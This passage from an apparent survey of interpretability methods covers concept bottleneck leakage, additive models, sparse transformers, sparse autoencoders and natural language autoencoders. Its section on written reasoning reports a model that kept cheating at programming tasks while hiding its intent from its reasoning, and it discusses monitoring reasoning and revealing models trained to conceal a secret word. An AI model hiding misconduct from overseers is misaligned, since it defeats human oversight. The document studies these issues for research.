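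A *concept bottleneck model* makes its prediction in two steps. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one that grades knee arthritis. A neural network predicts values for ten concepts from an X-ray. Radiologists use these concepts, which include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A second, smaller network receives only those ten values and predicts the grade.

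A radiologist can read and change the ten values. If the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur, she can set that value to "absent", and the second network recalculates the grade.

Training requires examples in which people have labelled both the concepts and the answer. Koh and colleagues compared three methods:

- **Independent training** fits the two steps separately, and the second step learns from the human concept labels.
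- **Sequential training** fits the first step, then trains the second on the first step's predictions.
- **Joint training** fits both steps at once by minimising: error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts.

The number λ determines how much the concepts count. As it approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network that ignores the concept labels.

Koh and colleagues also tested the methods on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape as concepts.

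| Training | Species wrong | Attributes wrong, on average | Typical error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays. It did reduce accuracy on the birds, but joint training closed most of the gap. Koh and colleagues note that joint training can modify the concepts to improve the answer, much as tuning could move the curves for "warm" and "hot".

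### How a concept's value can carry extra information

Most of these models pass each concept to the second step as a probability, such as 0.94, instead of a yes or no. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain the problem with a model that must tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the concepts should be no help. But suppose the first step produces these values:

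| Photograph | "Fur" | "Tail" | "Fur" minus "tail" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.96 | 0.94 | +0.02 |
| Dog | 0.94 | 0.96 | −0.02 |

The second step can identify every animal from the sign of the difference, but a person reading the values learns only that the animal has fur and a tail. This is called *leakage*, where a concept's value carries information that helps predict the answer but is not part of what the concept's name means.

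Joint training strongly favours such a code. Error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, which is 0.062 for a value of 0.94 and 0.041 for a value of 0.96. Lowering one value from 0.96 to 0.94 therefore adds about 0.02 to the concept error, or only 0.0002 after weighting if λ is 0.01. Guessing between cat and dog gives an error of 0.69, and the code removes nearly all of it.

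Leakage can occur even if the first step learns nothing about the final task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a network on two concepts, whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. The correct value was therefore always "no". A second network had to decide from the two probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. It was right 69% of the time, instead of the expected 50%. The probabilities varied slightly from image to image, and this variation followed the main way the images differed. That difference alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

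In another of their experiments, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the model had concepts for only two of the facts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a network given the true values of those two facts scored 0.875, the most they allow. The jointly trained concept model scored 0.999, so the concepts named after those two facts must also have carried information about the third.

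Havasi and colleagues measured how often bird-classification models got all 112 attributes of a photograph right. "Soft" models pass on a probability for each attribute, and "hard" models pass on only a yes or no.

| Model | All attributes right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
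| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, attributes predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ at 0.01, the model almost never got all of a bird's attributes right, yet it named the species about as well as any other model. Koh and colleagues had used the same λ for their joint bird model, which had the lowest average attribute error in their comparison. That error, 3.1% over 112 attributes, averages three or four mistakes per bird, but it does not show whether the mistakes are concentrated in a few birds or spread across nearly all of them.

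Leakage also interferes with corrections. Koh and colleagues had reported that accuracy rose substantially when they replaced wrong concept values with right ones. But Havasi and colleagues found that the same replacements quickly lowered the accuracy of soft models with sequential or joint training, because setting "fur" to exactly 1 erases any other information the number carried. A radiologist who corrected a concept value in such a model could therefore make its answer worse.

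### How leakage differs from drift

Leakage and the drift of fuzzy sets both happen because training rewards accurate answers even if the model reaches them by using a word in a new way. But concept bottleneck models have a safeguard that fuzzy systems lack, because people have labelled attributes such as "black wings" and "white belly" in the training photographs. Swapping those two names would raise the model's error at once.

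Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that training on concept labels requires each value to predict its concept but does not stop it from encoding other information, in the worst case the entire image. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and uses it to classify people as male.

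A check against human labels would therefore expose a word whose meaning has drifted but could miss a leaking concept. After tuning, the heater classifies a room at 20 °C as slightly "hot" and not at all "warm", which any reader would dispute. The cat in the photograph does have fur, so the "fur" concept could match its human label even while leaking.

Drift is also easier to inspect than leakage. Anyone can plot the tuned curve for "hot" and work out the heater's setting from it, whereas a concept's value comes from a network with millions of parameters. However, rounding concept values to yes or no removes most leakage, while rounding membership degrees would not move a misplaced curve.

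Some newer concept models don't use human labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one in which a language model proposes the concepts and a second model supplies the training values by scoring how well images match phrases. The names then depend on how that second model matches words to images, so they have less protection against ordinary drift.

### Remedies for leakage

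Hard concepts work well if the list of concepts is complete. In the bird experiment, the best hard model predicted the attributes one after another, so it could learn which ones occur together. Its accuracy was within a percentage point of the best soft model's. The comparison slightly favours the hard models, because Havasi and colleagues gave them a more flexible second step.

Hard models can fail badly if the list is incomplete. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) tested six designs on PartImageNet, a collection of images labelled for 40 object parts and 158 object classes. Many classes share the same parts.

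| Model | Parts right | Class right |
|---|---|---|
| Three hard designs | 98% | 9–10% |
| Classifier that receives the true parts | – | about 12% |
| Three soft designs | 98–99% | 71–75% |
| Ordinary network | – | 77% |

The soft models were about six times as accurate as the true concepts allow, so most of their accuracy must have come from information that the concepts' names don't describe. Anyone who looked only at the first column would conclude that all six designs worked as intended.

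One of the soft designs was Almudévar and colleagues' own remedy, which adds a penalty to training. For each concept, the penalty is proportional to

(value − target)²

where the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. If every cat and every dog has exactly 3 for "fur", the value has no room for a code. Almudévar and colleagues report that the penalty creates a true bottleneck. In Alshami and colleagues' tests, however, their model classified 72% of the PartImageNet images correctly, so a great deal of information was still getting through. On the birds, it got only 72% of the attributes right, compared with 95% or 96% for the other designs. A different weight on the penalty might give better results.

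Havasi and colleagues proposed adding a separate set of unnamed values for whatever the concepts leave out. They also estimate how much of the useful information the named concepts contain:

completeness = (information about the answer in the concepts) / (information about the answer in the concepts and the image together)

A completeness of 0.6 would mean that the named concepts contain 60% of the information that could help predict the answer. The reader still would not know what the unnamed values mean, but could see how much the explanation omits.

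Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers should stop trying to remove all leakage, because people can rarely list every concept a task requires. A model with no concept for scales, for example, will struggle to recognise reptiles unless the information gets through some other way. He calls leakage benign if the model remains accurate and people can still correct its concepts, and he proposes training the model to give good answers after such corrections.

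This is a reasonable standard for users who mainly want to correct the model, but it is less suitable for those who want to know why the model gave an answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks. But users of a hard model can tell from its poor accuracy that concepts are missing, while a leaking model gives accurate answers along with reasons that do not account for them.

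Researchers also disagree about how to measure leakage. Alshami and colleagues use a score called concept-to-label leakage:

leakage = max(0, I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer y. I(ĉ, y) is how much of that uncertainty the model's value for a concept removes, and I(c, y) is how much the true value removes. If the true value of "fur" removes 20% of the uncertainty and the model's value removes 35%, the leakage is 0.15. The score is computed for one concept at a time, so it can miss information that comes from comparing two concepts.

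A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average leakage of 0.052 for the standard design, 0.098 and 0.108 for two others, and 0.002 for a fourth. The fourth design's score is so low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Like the short heater's perfect Nauck's index, this score doesn't reflect what the formula was meant to measure.

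Other tests examine whether the first step uses the right part of the image. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, by majority vote, so a network could identify the species first and then output its attributes. Alshami and colleagues tested models on synthetic pictures in which one attribute had been replaced by another. The models detected the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, below chance. An early study, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

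### Trees and additive models

Some models avoid leakage because people can read the entire model and its terms are the names of measurements in the data. A sparse decision tree, for example, consists of a few questions such as "is the patient under 60?", and the training program adds a question only if it improves accuracy enough. The program sets the cutoff at 60, but it prints that number, and "age" means the same thing before and after training. These models are the best support for Rudin's argument that a simple model often predicts as well as a complex one.

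An *additive model* learns a separate curve for each input and adds up their heights:

prediction = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + …

A doctor can look up a patient's age on the first curve and see exactly how much it adds to the predicted risk. Many versions also include terms for pairs of inputs, such as f₁₂(age, blood pressure), which a contour map can show.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 data sets. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used additive model with pair terms, had the best average rank, 2.75. LightGBM (2.80) and XGBoost (3.20) combine many decision trees and are standard choices when accuracy is the only goal. On the 24 real-world data sets, LightGBM scored slightly higher than EBM, 0.909 to 0.908 where 1 is perfect, so EBM's lead came from the synthetic data. *Selecting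 Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) also found EBM more accurate than XGBoost on a collection of data sets with numerical answers. For tables of meaningful measurements, a model can therefore be as accurate as the standard black boxes and still have a form that people can draw.

However, an additive model may have too many charts to read. With d inputs, it can have d curves and d(d − 1)/2 contour maps. That is 55 charts for 10 inputs and 465 for 30, although designers usually include only some of the pairs. In the 40-data-set comparison, EBM's average complexity count was 3,273, and two smaller models scored 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points lower. In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw even an eight-feature formula were worse at guessing the model's predictions.

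The individual charts can also be hard to read. According to *BAM* (Koike, 2026), the contour maps that programs such as EBM learn are often too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or check against what she knows. Koike restricts every pair term to a single smooth hill whose sides may have different slopes. On six data sets, this model was about as accurate as standard additive models without pair terms and nearly as accurate as those with them.

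Even a smooth curve can mislead if two inputs rise and fall together. Suppose a room has two thermometers, T₁ and T₂, that always agree. The formulas 3T₁ and 5T₁ − 2T₂ give identical predictions, but someone reading the second might think that a higher reading on T₂ lowers the result. The same problem arose with the two versions of the heater, which had different formulas but the same output.

### Transformers with few connections

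Language models are much harder to make readable. Most are *transformers*, neural networks that predict the next piece of a text. Their learned settings are mostly *weights*, which determine how strongly one internal unit affects another. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tried to simplify such networks by removing nearly all of the connections during training. After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each block of the network and sets the others to zero. It starts with all the weights and gradually keeps fewer. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each unit then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many units.

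Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest *circuit*, a set of units that can do the task while every other unit is held at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the network depended on it.

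The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. A later part of the network uses the first unit to find the opening mark, then copies the second unit's value, which determines the closing mark.

A second circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake when they tested it, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. This is stronger evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone, because the researchers used their reading of the circuit to predict an error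 they had not yet seen.

The evidence covers very little of what the models do. Gao and colleagues studied three circuits closely, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They chose names for the units after training, and only some units kept the same meaning across all the training text. Their main measure of interpretability is the number of connections in a circuit, which is similar to counting the rules in a fuzzy system, and they describe it as only a proxy.

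Sparsity also made models of the same total size worse at predicting code. Making the network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved prediction and made the circuits smaller. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had not got beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they consider it infeasible to build the most capable models this way. They hope instead to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. In early tests, they linked a sparse model to an ordinary network, changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark, and carried the change over to the ordinary network, which became much more likely to produce the other mark.

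Later research has examined such models in more detail without making them much larger. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether single weights have meanings that people can state. In the sparse models, including one of OpenAI's, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had such meanings, a far larger fraction than in an ordinary network with about 70 million weights.

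### Written reasoning

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* is in ordinary language, so reading it seems to require no special skill. It is also part of the computation, because the model uses all the words it has already written to produce the next one. But the network also does a great deal of calculation between words, and the text may leave out something that affected the answer. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes the computation that produced the output.

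Researchers often test faithfulness with hints. They ask a model a question, ask it again with a hint added, and look for cases in which the hint changed the answer. They then calculate

omission rate = (changed answers whose reasoning does not mention the hint) / (all changed answers)

The rate varies greatly with the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful hints less than 2% of the time. Another study reviewed in *Lie to Me* found that three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training, but it tested only whether models would go along with a user's opinion, which is one kind of hint. A single omission rate therefore cannot describe a model, and these figures may not hold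 for the much more capable models of late 2026.

Training can change what a model's written reasoning reveals. If a developer rewards only correct answers, the reasoning need not be complete, just as a fuzzy system trained only to reduce prediction error need not use "hot" to mean hot. If the developer also penalises reasoning that mentions bad behaviour, the model can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by no longer mentioning it. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that, under strong pressure of this kind, a model kept cheating at programming tasks but stopped revealing the intention in its written reasoning, so the reasoning looked better to a reader but was less informative.

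The research organisation METR argued in a 2025 post, *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*, cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), that an incomplete record can still be useful. An overseer who wants to catch misconduct does not need a full account of every answer. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10 of 1,000 tasks and its reasoning reveals 6 of those violations. Someone who reads the reasoning can stop all 6. Of the 994 tasks whose records look innocent, 4 still contain violations, so a clean record lowers the chance of a violation from 1% to about 0.4%. The reasoning is likely to be most informative on tasks too hard for the model to do without writing down intermediate steps.

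How much an overseer can rely on the text also depends on what she is looking for. In its reasoning on the logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 nearly always mentioned the harmful hints it used but almost never mentioned the helpful ones. An overseer could therefore have read the reasoning to check for the use of harmful hints, but she could rarely have learned from it whether the model had solved a puzzle by itself or with a helpful hint.

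## Putting labels on the internal features of language models

Developers don't train most language models to be readable inside. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which researchers call its activity. To explain the model, researchers have to find units of meaning in that activity after training and then label them. Designers of fuzzy systems had a similar task when a program fitted the curves first and they had to name them afterward.

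### Why single neurons are hard to name

A single neuron, which supplies one number in the list, is the obvious unit to label, but it often responds to several unrelated things. A label such as "coffee" would then cover only some of the text that activates it. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, attribute these mixed responses to *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

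Suppose "coffee" produces the activity (1, 0) in two neurons, "music" produces (0, 1) and "law" produces (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron is active for both coffee and law, so no single word describes it.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a test of how well descriptions fit single neurons. A language model described each of 100 randomly chosen neurons from the texts that activated it most. Using only that description, the model then tried to identify which of 20 new texts activated the neuron, as half of them did. It was right 56.5% of the time for neurons in an ordinary network, where guessing would give 50%, and 86.6% of the time for neurons in a network built to keep most of its neurons inactive.

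### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few features out of many. A *feature* is a pattern of activity that researchers treat as one unit of meaning, such as (0.6, 0.8) for law. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard equations:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

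x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ zᵢ

1. **Encode.** The first equation turns the activity x into a much longer list z, which gives the strength of each feature. ReLU replaces negative values with zero.
2. **Decode.** The second equation multiplies each feature's pattern by its strength and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of the original activity.
3. **Train.** The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

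Some designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

Suppose the two neurons have the activity (3, 4). The autoencoder could describe this as 3 units of coffee plus 4 of music, or as 5 units of law. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours "law". If the text was about music in a coffee shop, "law" is the wrong description, but you could not detect the error from the loss.

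The loss doesn't reward readable features either. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the loss would be just as low if the features meant nothing to a person.

### Labels written by a language model

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features or more, so researchers usually have a language model label them. The program collects texts in which a feature is active and asks the language model what they have in common. It then gives a language model the resulting label and asks it to predict how active the feature will be in other texts. In the original method, the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. A cheaper version, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses, asks only whether the feature will be active:

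score = correct predictions / texts tested

A label can be too broad or too narrow and still score well when the program tests it on ten texts that activate the feature and ten random texts that do not. For example, a feature that responds only to espresso might have the label "drinks", and one that responds to the letters "coff" in any word might have the label "coffee".

| Feature responds to | Label | Active texts predicted correctly | Silent texts predicted correctly | Score | Correlation |
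|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| espresso | "drinks" | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 (one mentions tea) | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| the letters "coff" | "coffee" | 9 of 10 (one mentions a coffin) | 10 of 10 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Harder texts would reveal both errors. If all ten silent texts were about tea and wine, the label "drinks" would get every one of them wrong and score 0.5. The label "coffee" would also score 0.5 if all ten active texts were about coffins, because it would get all of those wrong.

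The choice of texts affects scores in practice too. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores on randomly chosen fragments alone than on a mixture that included the most strongly activating ones. The features still scored higher than the alternatives the researchers compared them with. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, calls a label weakly supported if the only evidence is selected examples that activate the feature. Stronger support requires testing the label on texts that nearly fit it and checking whether it distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

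### A coffee feature that responded to coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined publicly available autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Each of the model's 32 layers had its own autoencoder with more than 30,000 features, and a language model had written the labels. A feature in layer 29 with the label "references to coffee" also responded to "coffin". Another, whose label was about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, responded to a photographer's exposure settings. A third, whose label was about climate change, was active on nearly 97% of all pieces of text.

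Layer 18 alone had five features with labels about coffee. For each one, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that suited its label, such as "Urban roast bar" for "references to cafés and coffee culture". If the labels captured the differences between the features, each feature should have been the most active one on its own list, but only two of the five were. The feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" responded to "cup of poison" but not to the word "coffee" by itself.

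The same study also found labels that fitted well. One of the coffee features in layer 18 responded to coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, and its activity rose steadily across four groups of sentences, ranging from unrelated to coffee to clearly about it. Features for regret and mourning, for phrases such as "would have", and for lists also matched their labels. A feature that responds to terms in three languages cannot depend only on the spelling of one English word, so this is good evidence that some features track recognisable concepts. Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so the study can't show what share of labels is right.

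### One label for many features

A label can be true of a feature and still not identify it. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalysed 722 features from two small models that experts had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features in 18 layers. On average, knowing a feature's label left about as much uncertainty about which feature it was as a choice among seven.

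In their notes, the experts described some of the "plural nouns" features as active in algebra, and others as active in scientific writing or in several languages. The short label left out these differences, but the omission does not lower an ordinary score, because "plural nouns" correctly predicts activity for all of these features.

McCann proposes a *discrimination score* to measure how well a label distinguishes a feature from similar ones. For a feature f and a similar feature g, the program finds pairs of texts, one that activates f but not g and one that activates g but not f. The score is the share of pairs in which a language model, given f's label, correctly picks the text that activates f. If the label "plural nouns" fits both features equally well, the score is about 0.5.

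The 82% figure probably overstates the problem for features in general. Most of the common labels concern singular and plural forms or gender, so the experts had labelled many features from one small area of grammar. A network may also need information about plurals in many layers, in which case the same label would be right for each layer. McCann expects labels written by language models to be even less specific, but he did not test any.

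### Good scores from untrained networks

If a good label score showed that the model had learned a feature, labels for a network that had learned nothing should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random parameters. They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model write and test the labels.

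The features of random networks often scored about as well as those of trained ones, especially in the larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, so no word had a consistent representation. The features from this control scored close to chance, so the test can detect features that have no pattern to describe.

The labels for random networks can still be correct. A random network passes on information about which word it has received, so a feature can respond reliably to "lion" without the network having learned anything about lions. Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores did not reflect. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected of more abstract concepts, whereas features in random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words at any depth.

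Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model unchanged and restricted how they trained the autoencoder. In one version they froze the encoder at random values, in another they froze the features' patterns, and in a third they kept those patterns close to their random starting values. They report label scores of 0.87 for the restricted versions and 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder.

They also made artificial activity from 3,200 known features so they could check the autoencoders' features against the true ones. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activity. Yet three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, chiefly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activity fairly well from the wrong features.

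### A vocabulary that changes between runs

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, so researchers can train it twice on identical data, with different random numbers, and compare the features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this for several language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for patterns that point in the same direction and 0 for patterns at right angles. The coffee and law patterns in the two-neuron example have a similarity of 0.6. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if its best match in the other run had a similarity of at least 0.7, both in how the autoencoder detects the feature and in how it reconstructs activity from it.

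By this standard, two autoencoders for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Some features from one run had no close match in the other but still had high-scoring labels, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Each run therefore misses some features that people could easily name. Mencar and Castiello had found that fuzzy rules changed when the training data changed slightly, but here both autoencoders in each pair were trained on the same data.

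Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an early language model, and found that on average about 75% of the features from one run reappeared in another. This percentage is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the autoencoders were smaller and only the patterns used for reconstruction were compared.

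Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the stable ones harmed the reconstruction much more, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. Stable features also had better label scores, and their labels more often described phrases or groups of related meanings. The labels of unstable features often described word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

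The unstable features were not just noise, because as a group they covered much the same region of the model's activity in every run. Each run divided that region differently. In the two-neuron example, the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) can describe any activity, but so can (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Someone who wants a feature that will reappear after retraining can choose a stable one, though its label may still be wrong.

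The vocabulary also depends on how many features the designer allows. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, added features from larger autoencoders to smaller ones. A new feature that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller autoencoder had missed, while one that made it worse carried information the smaller autoencoder already represented in another way. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, say that about a third of the larger autoencoder's features were missing from the smaller one.

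Larger autoencoders also combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can have six features, one for each colour and shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, and describe it with the single feature "blue square". If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, the penalty is 2λ for the two separate features but only about 1.4λ for the combined one. Training therefore favours the combination, and a researcher who finds no feature for "square" might wrongly conclude that the model does not represent squares.

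Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in real models by training a second autoencoder on the patterns of an existing one. The second autoencoder split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that no single autoencoder size is right for every purpose and recommended trying several.

### How these labels compare with linguistic terms

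| | Tuned fuzzy system | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| What the word names | a curve over one measured input | a pattern across many neurons |
| What training rewards | accurate predictions | accurate reconstruction with few active features |
| When somebody chooses the word | usually before tuning | after training |
| Effect of swapping two words on the training error | none | none |
| Typical fault | the curve moves away from the word | the word never fitted the feature |
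| How to check the word | plot the curve | predict the feature's activity on new texts |

In both fuzzy systems and autoencoders, people attach words to mathematical objects that a program fits for another purpose. In a fuzzy system, tuning can move the curve labeled "warm" without changing the label, whereas an autoencoder's features are already fixed when people label them. Developers also do not normally train the language model on these labels, so training does not push it to make them look right.

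Labelled features can also be tested in a way that most fuzzy systems could not. Unlike swapping "warm" and "hot" in a fuzzy system, swapping the feature labels "coffee" and "tennis" would ruin both label scores, because the texts contain the words people use for these subjects. The test is much better at catching gross errors like this than at catching labels that are slightly too broad.

In one respect, labels on features are a weaker guide than linguistic terms, because a fuzzy system computes its output from its curves, while a language model does not use the autoencoder. Determining whether the model uses the patterns that the autoencoder finds requires causal tests.

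### Descriptions in free text

Some newer methods describe a model's activity in sentences instead of using a fixed list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two modified copies of a language model. The first turns the model's activity at one point in a text into a short description. The second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is accurate.

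Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work mainly at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, measure success as

variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activity)

For three Claude models, the result was between 0.6 and 0.8. But a description can help the second copy without being true, much as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. This is Šekrst and Geld's main objection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that the reward does not require readable text. They first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, because some early runs without this step produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

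To check whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased them, translated them into French or changed the order of the points. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. The researchers also had a language model compare the descriptions with the original text. It found a substantial rate of false claims, which stayed about the same throughout training. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred at several points in the text.

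These comparisons can test only claims about the text. Claims about what the model is planning or suspects can't be checked against the text, so researchers need other evidence. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions had mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, which they later found. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", which is a stronger claim than these checks can support.

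Other researchers have used cases where they know the answer. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests on models that had learned to conceal a secret word. Descriptions of the difference between each model's activity and the original model's revealed the word in most cases. When the researchers combined activity as in the analogy "king minus man plus woman", the descriptions usually named the target of the analogy but rarely the subtracted word.

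*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares these methods with *activation oracles*, which are modified copies of the model that answer specific questions about its activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the question can suggest an answer. In their tests, rewording a question could change an oracle's score by 10%.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions of a model's internal activity contain information that the model can't report when asked directly. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activity than when it read the text itself.

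All of Bazzani and Mossing's test scores rose during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about the methods the model might have used on mathematics problems. Training adjusts the words themselves here, so free-text descriptions resemble tuned fuzzy terms more than feature labels do.

Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which made the claims less likely to be false but also less informative. They therefore used this reward only for a final 50 rounds, which substantially reduced false claims with little loss on most other tests.

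## Testing whether mechanistic explanations are true and useful

A feature's label can correctly predict when the feature is active even if the language model never uses that feature. Researchers test whether the model uses it by changing the model's activity while it runs and checking whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. Few researchers ran such tests on fuzzy systems, partly because these systems were known to compute their output from their printed rules. Assilian came closest to such a test when he narrowed a faulty rule and ran the steam engine again.

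### Changing one part of a model

*Ablation* switches off part of a model, usually by setting that part's activity to zero or to its average. If the output changes, the model was probably relying on that part. If the output doesn't change, the part may still matter, because another part can compensate for its loss. *Steering* adds or subtracts a pattern of activity to push the model towards or away from a behaviour.

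*Activation patching* copies activity from one run of the model into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a model that knows where famous landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activity of one part.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that part's activity with the stored version.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

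If it answers "Paris", the part seems to matter for recalling where a landmark is.

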